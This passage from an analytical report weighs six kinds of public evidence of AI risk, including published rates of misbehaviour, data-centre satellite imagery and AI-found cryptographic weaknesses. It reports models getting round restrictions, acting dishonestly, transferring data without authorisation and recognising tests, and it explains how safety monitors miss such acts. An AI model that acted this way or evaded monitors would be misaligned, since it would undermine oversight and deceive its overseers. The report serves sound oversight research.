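Most of the documented response has been to change how people run tests. The institute now requires a positive reason to give models internet access and is building monitors that can block an action as it happens. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar blocking system, which ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. These changes are useful, but they are more like a laboratory improving its safety rules after an accident than governments limiting a chemical.

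### Published rates of misbehaviour

A regular count of misbehaviour in models that people actually use would answer two objections at once. Nobody would have contrived the situations, and a steady series would show a trend that scattered incidents cannot. AI companies already calculate some of these figures. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's documentation for its Mythos Preview model, lists what the company's monitoring found:

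- Getting round a restriction: under 0.01% of completions (single responses by the model)
- Giving a subordinate agent more permissions than it should have: under 0.01%
- Clear dishonesty: under 0.0002%
- Unauthorised transfer of data: under 0.0002%

These rates are low, but what they mean depends on the unit. An agent on a long job may produce a thousand completions. If each had an independent 0.01% chance of getting round a restriction, the chance of at least one such event during the job would be:

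1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Failures probably cluster in difficult tasks, so the true figure would be lower for a typical task and higher for a hard one. A failure rate per task, grouped by difficulty, would be more informative than a rate per completion. In a service that handled 100 million completions a day, a 0.01% rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. If use grew fast enough, the percentage could fall every year while the number of people affected rose.

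A published rate also counts only the misbehavior that the monitor catches. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.020% of completions and the monitor detects half of those cases. The published rate is 0.010%. If the next model misbehaves in 0.030% of completions but the monitor detects only a quarter of those cases, the published rate drops to 0.0075%. Readers would see a 25% improvement even though the actual rate of misbehavior had risen by 50%.

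A monitor could miss a model's misbehaviour even if the model did not intend to hide it. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic thinks its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the company's incidents, because the model's reasoning gave a justification for what it did. Anthropic's researchers read only a small part of the traffic, about 50 cases a week that the monitor's automated stages pass on to them.

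Anthropic's August 2026 risk assessment raised its rating of the danger posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". METR reviewed the assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with "low" as their best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave much less credit to safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

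**Companies hold the data**, which limits outside scrutiny, as the October review shows. METR's reviewers saw a fuller version of the assessment than the public did, and some of the withheld examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the published version would therefore have been too reassured. Anthropic had some reason to withhold the examples, since a detailed list of a monitor's weaknesses would help anyone who wanted to evade it, possibly including a future model trained on the text.

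The terms of the review were also weak. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Readers know this only because METR told them, and they would not have learned of a vetoed review. METR received extensive private data for its November review of automated research. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on the redacted information.

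Such rates would do well on most of the tests if companies published them using a common definition. They would measure the real world, build up a baseline and be updated every few months. A percentage is less striking than a map, but people understand unemployment and crime rates without much trouble. The main weakness is a lack of independence, since the figures have so far been used mostly in the companies' own assessments and by the few outsiders they invite in. Governments could use their new reporting rules for AI developers to require a comparable rate.

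### Satellite images of data centres

Only one of the six candidates produces pictures from space. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, follows the construction of the largest data centres using satellite images, building permits and company announcements. Cooling equipment is especially useful. Almost all the electricity that computer chips use turns into heat, so the size and number of the cooling units outside indicate how much power the building can handle.

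For illustration, suppose an image shows 250 cooling units that can each remove 2 megawatts of heat. If each chip, with its share of the other equipment, uses 2 kilowatts:

- Power capacity = 250 × 2 = 500 megawatts
- Chips = 500,000 kilowatts ÷ 2 kilowatts = 250,000

The estimate of the site's power is rough, because spare cooling units can make the site look more powerful than it is and the roof doesn't show whether a hall is empty or full. In late 2025, Epoch expected the first sites to reach a capacity of one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, during 2026.

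These satellite images do well on the tests. They record something physical, and an older image of the same field provides the baseline. Anyone can check them against pictures bought from a competing satellite operator. A viewer needs no training to see that a farm has become a complex of buildings. The satellite passes over again within days. No AI company has to give permission, and a model can't improve the result by recognising that it is being observed.

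Images of data centres show scale, but they cannot distinguish a building that trains a new model from one that answers customers' questions, or a safe model from a dangerous one. Unlike the ozone map, a map of data centres shows the source of the possible damage and not the damage itself. It may still alarm people, but about something other than the safety of the models. American opposition to data centres has mostly concerned electricity bills, water and pollution, and a developer could meet all those objections without making its models any safer.

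Such images may be more useful for enforcing an agreement. Governments that capped the computing power used for training would need to know where the large computing sites are, and satellites can find them without an inspector. Enforcing the cap would still require information from inside the sites, because the same chips can be used for permitted or forbidden purposes. Better algorithms would make the images less useful as a measure and the cap less effective.

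### Discoveries with security consequences

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. This cryptography relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but, as far as anyone knows, impractical to solve without a secret key. According to the joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, but they are not an immediate threat to the public. They do not affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind that uses different mathematics and is designed to withstand quantum computers.

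The companies had told the US government first, and officials acted before the public knew the reason. On 2 December the National Security Agency told those who run the country's most sensitive government networks to immediately speed up their move to the new methods, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI and Anthropic advance own cryptography deadlines after finding math weaknesses* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own moves, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

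This candidate has prompted the most direct official response, but it does badly on several of the tests. The companies named no algorithms, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods. The public has nothing to look at. There is also no baseline, because nobody counts how many serious weaknesses people find in a normal decade with and without AI. Another discovery may follow next month or in five years.

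Two things probably explain why the agencies acted so quickly. They had the expertise to check the finding themselves, so they did not need a layperson's version. Unlike DuPont's customers in 1987, they also had a replacement ready. The new standards already existed and plans to adopt them were under way, so an official who received the warning could give an order that day.

However, the remedy addressed only the weak cryptography and did not restrict the development of more capable models. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to the findings and promised safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks, but they argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The episode is strong evidence that AI can undermine the cryptography that banking and private communication depend on. Because the models did what their developers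 asked, it is not evidence of misalignment.

Secrecy also makes such discoveries harder to use as a public signal. Farman's group could publish the Halley readings because nobody could use them to make the hole larger. Publishing a way to break a widely used code, however, would help attackers before defenders had finished replacing it. The more dangerous a discovery is, the less of it outsiders can check at the time. Governments could reduce the problem by setting a date to publish the details after the code has been replaced. People could then judge whether the warning was justified and how much of the work the model had done.

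### What a long-running public record would require

The record most worth building would combine regular tests with rates from real use. The Halley observers took readings for decades before anyone knew what they would show, but AI is changing too fast for that approach. Time horizons are doubling about every 129 days, so even a five-year record would span models of widely different ability. The organisers would have to plan for this from the start.

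The first requirement would be definitions that do not change. "Getting round a restriction" must cover the same acts in 2030 as in 2026, with grades of severity and a count per task. When a test becomes too easy or a monitor improves, the old and new versions should run side by side on the same models for a while, as Shanklin ran a new Dobson instrument beside the old one. That requires developers to keep retired models available to testers. Without them, nobody could check whether a change in the score came from the model or the test.

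The record would also need a measured detection rate. Testers could insert known examples of misconduct into the logs and publish the share the monitor finds. If it catches 60 out of 100 planted cases, an observed rate of 0.006% suggests a true rate of about 0.010%, provided the planted cases are as hard to spot as real ones. Planted cases may be easier to spot, since people can plant only the kinds of misconduct they have thought of. Some tests should remain secret so that models don't learn them, and the published results should list separately the runs in which the model showed signs of recognising a test.

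Access is the hardest part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the nearest existing example. For this pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside their own businesses, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models and non-public data. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March, and participation was voluntary. A company that expected a bad result could decline the next invitation, and the record would then lack the results that mattered most. A legal duty to take part would prevent that, as would a rule that evaluators may publish without the company's consent after removing personal information and details that would help attackers.

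Privacy is a legitimate obstacle, because transcripts contain what users type. In the investigation of the July incident, a few researchers at the UK institute and Anthropic could analyse the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group worked from versions with sensitive information removed. A similar arrangement could let outsiders check a sample of the company's counts, though access to users' conversations would need tighter limits than access to test records.

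Independent monitoring requires more than one organisation. METR's reviews are valuable, but a single organisation can make a mistake, and it has to skip some models when it is short of staff. People would have reason to trust a result if two bodies with different methods and separate funding agreed on it. At least one should have public money promised for many years and a duty to publish on fixed dates, even when nothing has changed, because a record of unchanged results makes a later change visible.

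### The six candidates compared

The ratings in the table are judgements about each kind of evidence as it stood in December 2026. "Partly" means that the evidence meets a test only under certain conditions. A candidate can score high without being a good measure of danger. The data-centre images score best, but they show only how much computing capacity companies are building.

| Test | Time horizon | Staged demonstrations | Real incidents | Misbehaviour rates | Data-centre images | Security discoveries |
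|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It measures the world, not a forecast | Partly: set tasks | Partly: invented settings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It has a baseline | Yes, from 2019 | Partly: if scenarios stay the same | No | Partly: short and not standardised | Yes: earlier images | No |
| Independent observers confirm it | Partly: mostly one organisation | Partly | Partly: through shared transcripts | No | Yes | Partly: two companies and government agencies |
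| A layperson can read it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| It connects to personal harm | No | Partly: fictional victims | Partly: real targets, no harm found | Partly: depends on the act | No | Partly: no immediate threat |
| Its cause is testable | Partly | Partly: test recognition interferes | Partly: by replaying transcripts | Partly: needs company data | Partly: shows building, not purpose | Partly: methods are secret |
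| It recurs | Yes, with gaps | Partly: scenarios wear out | Irregularly | Yes, if companies publish | Yes | Irregularly |
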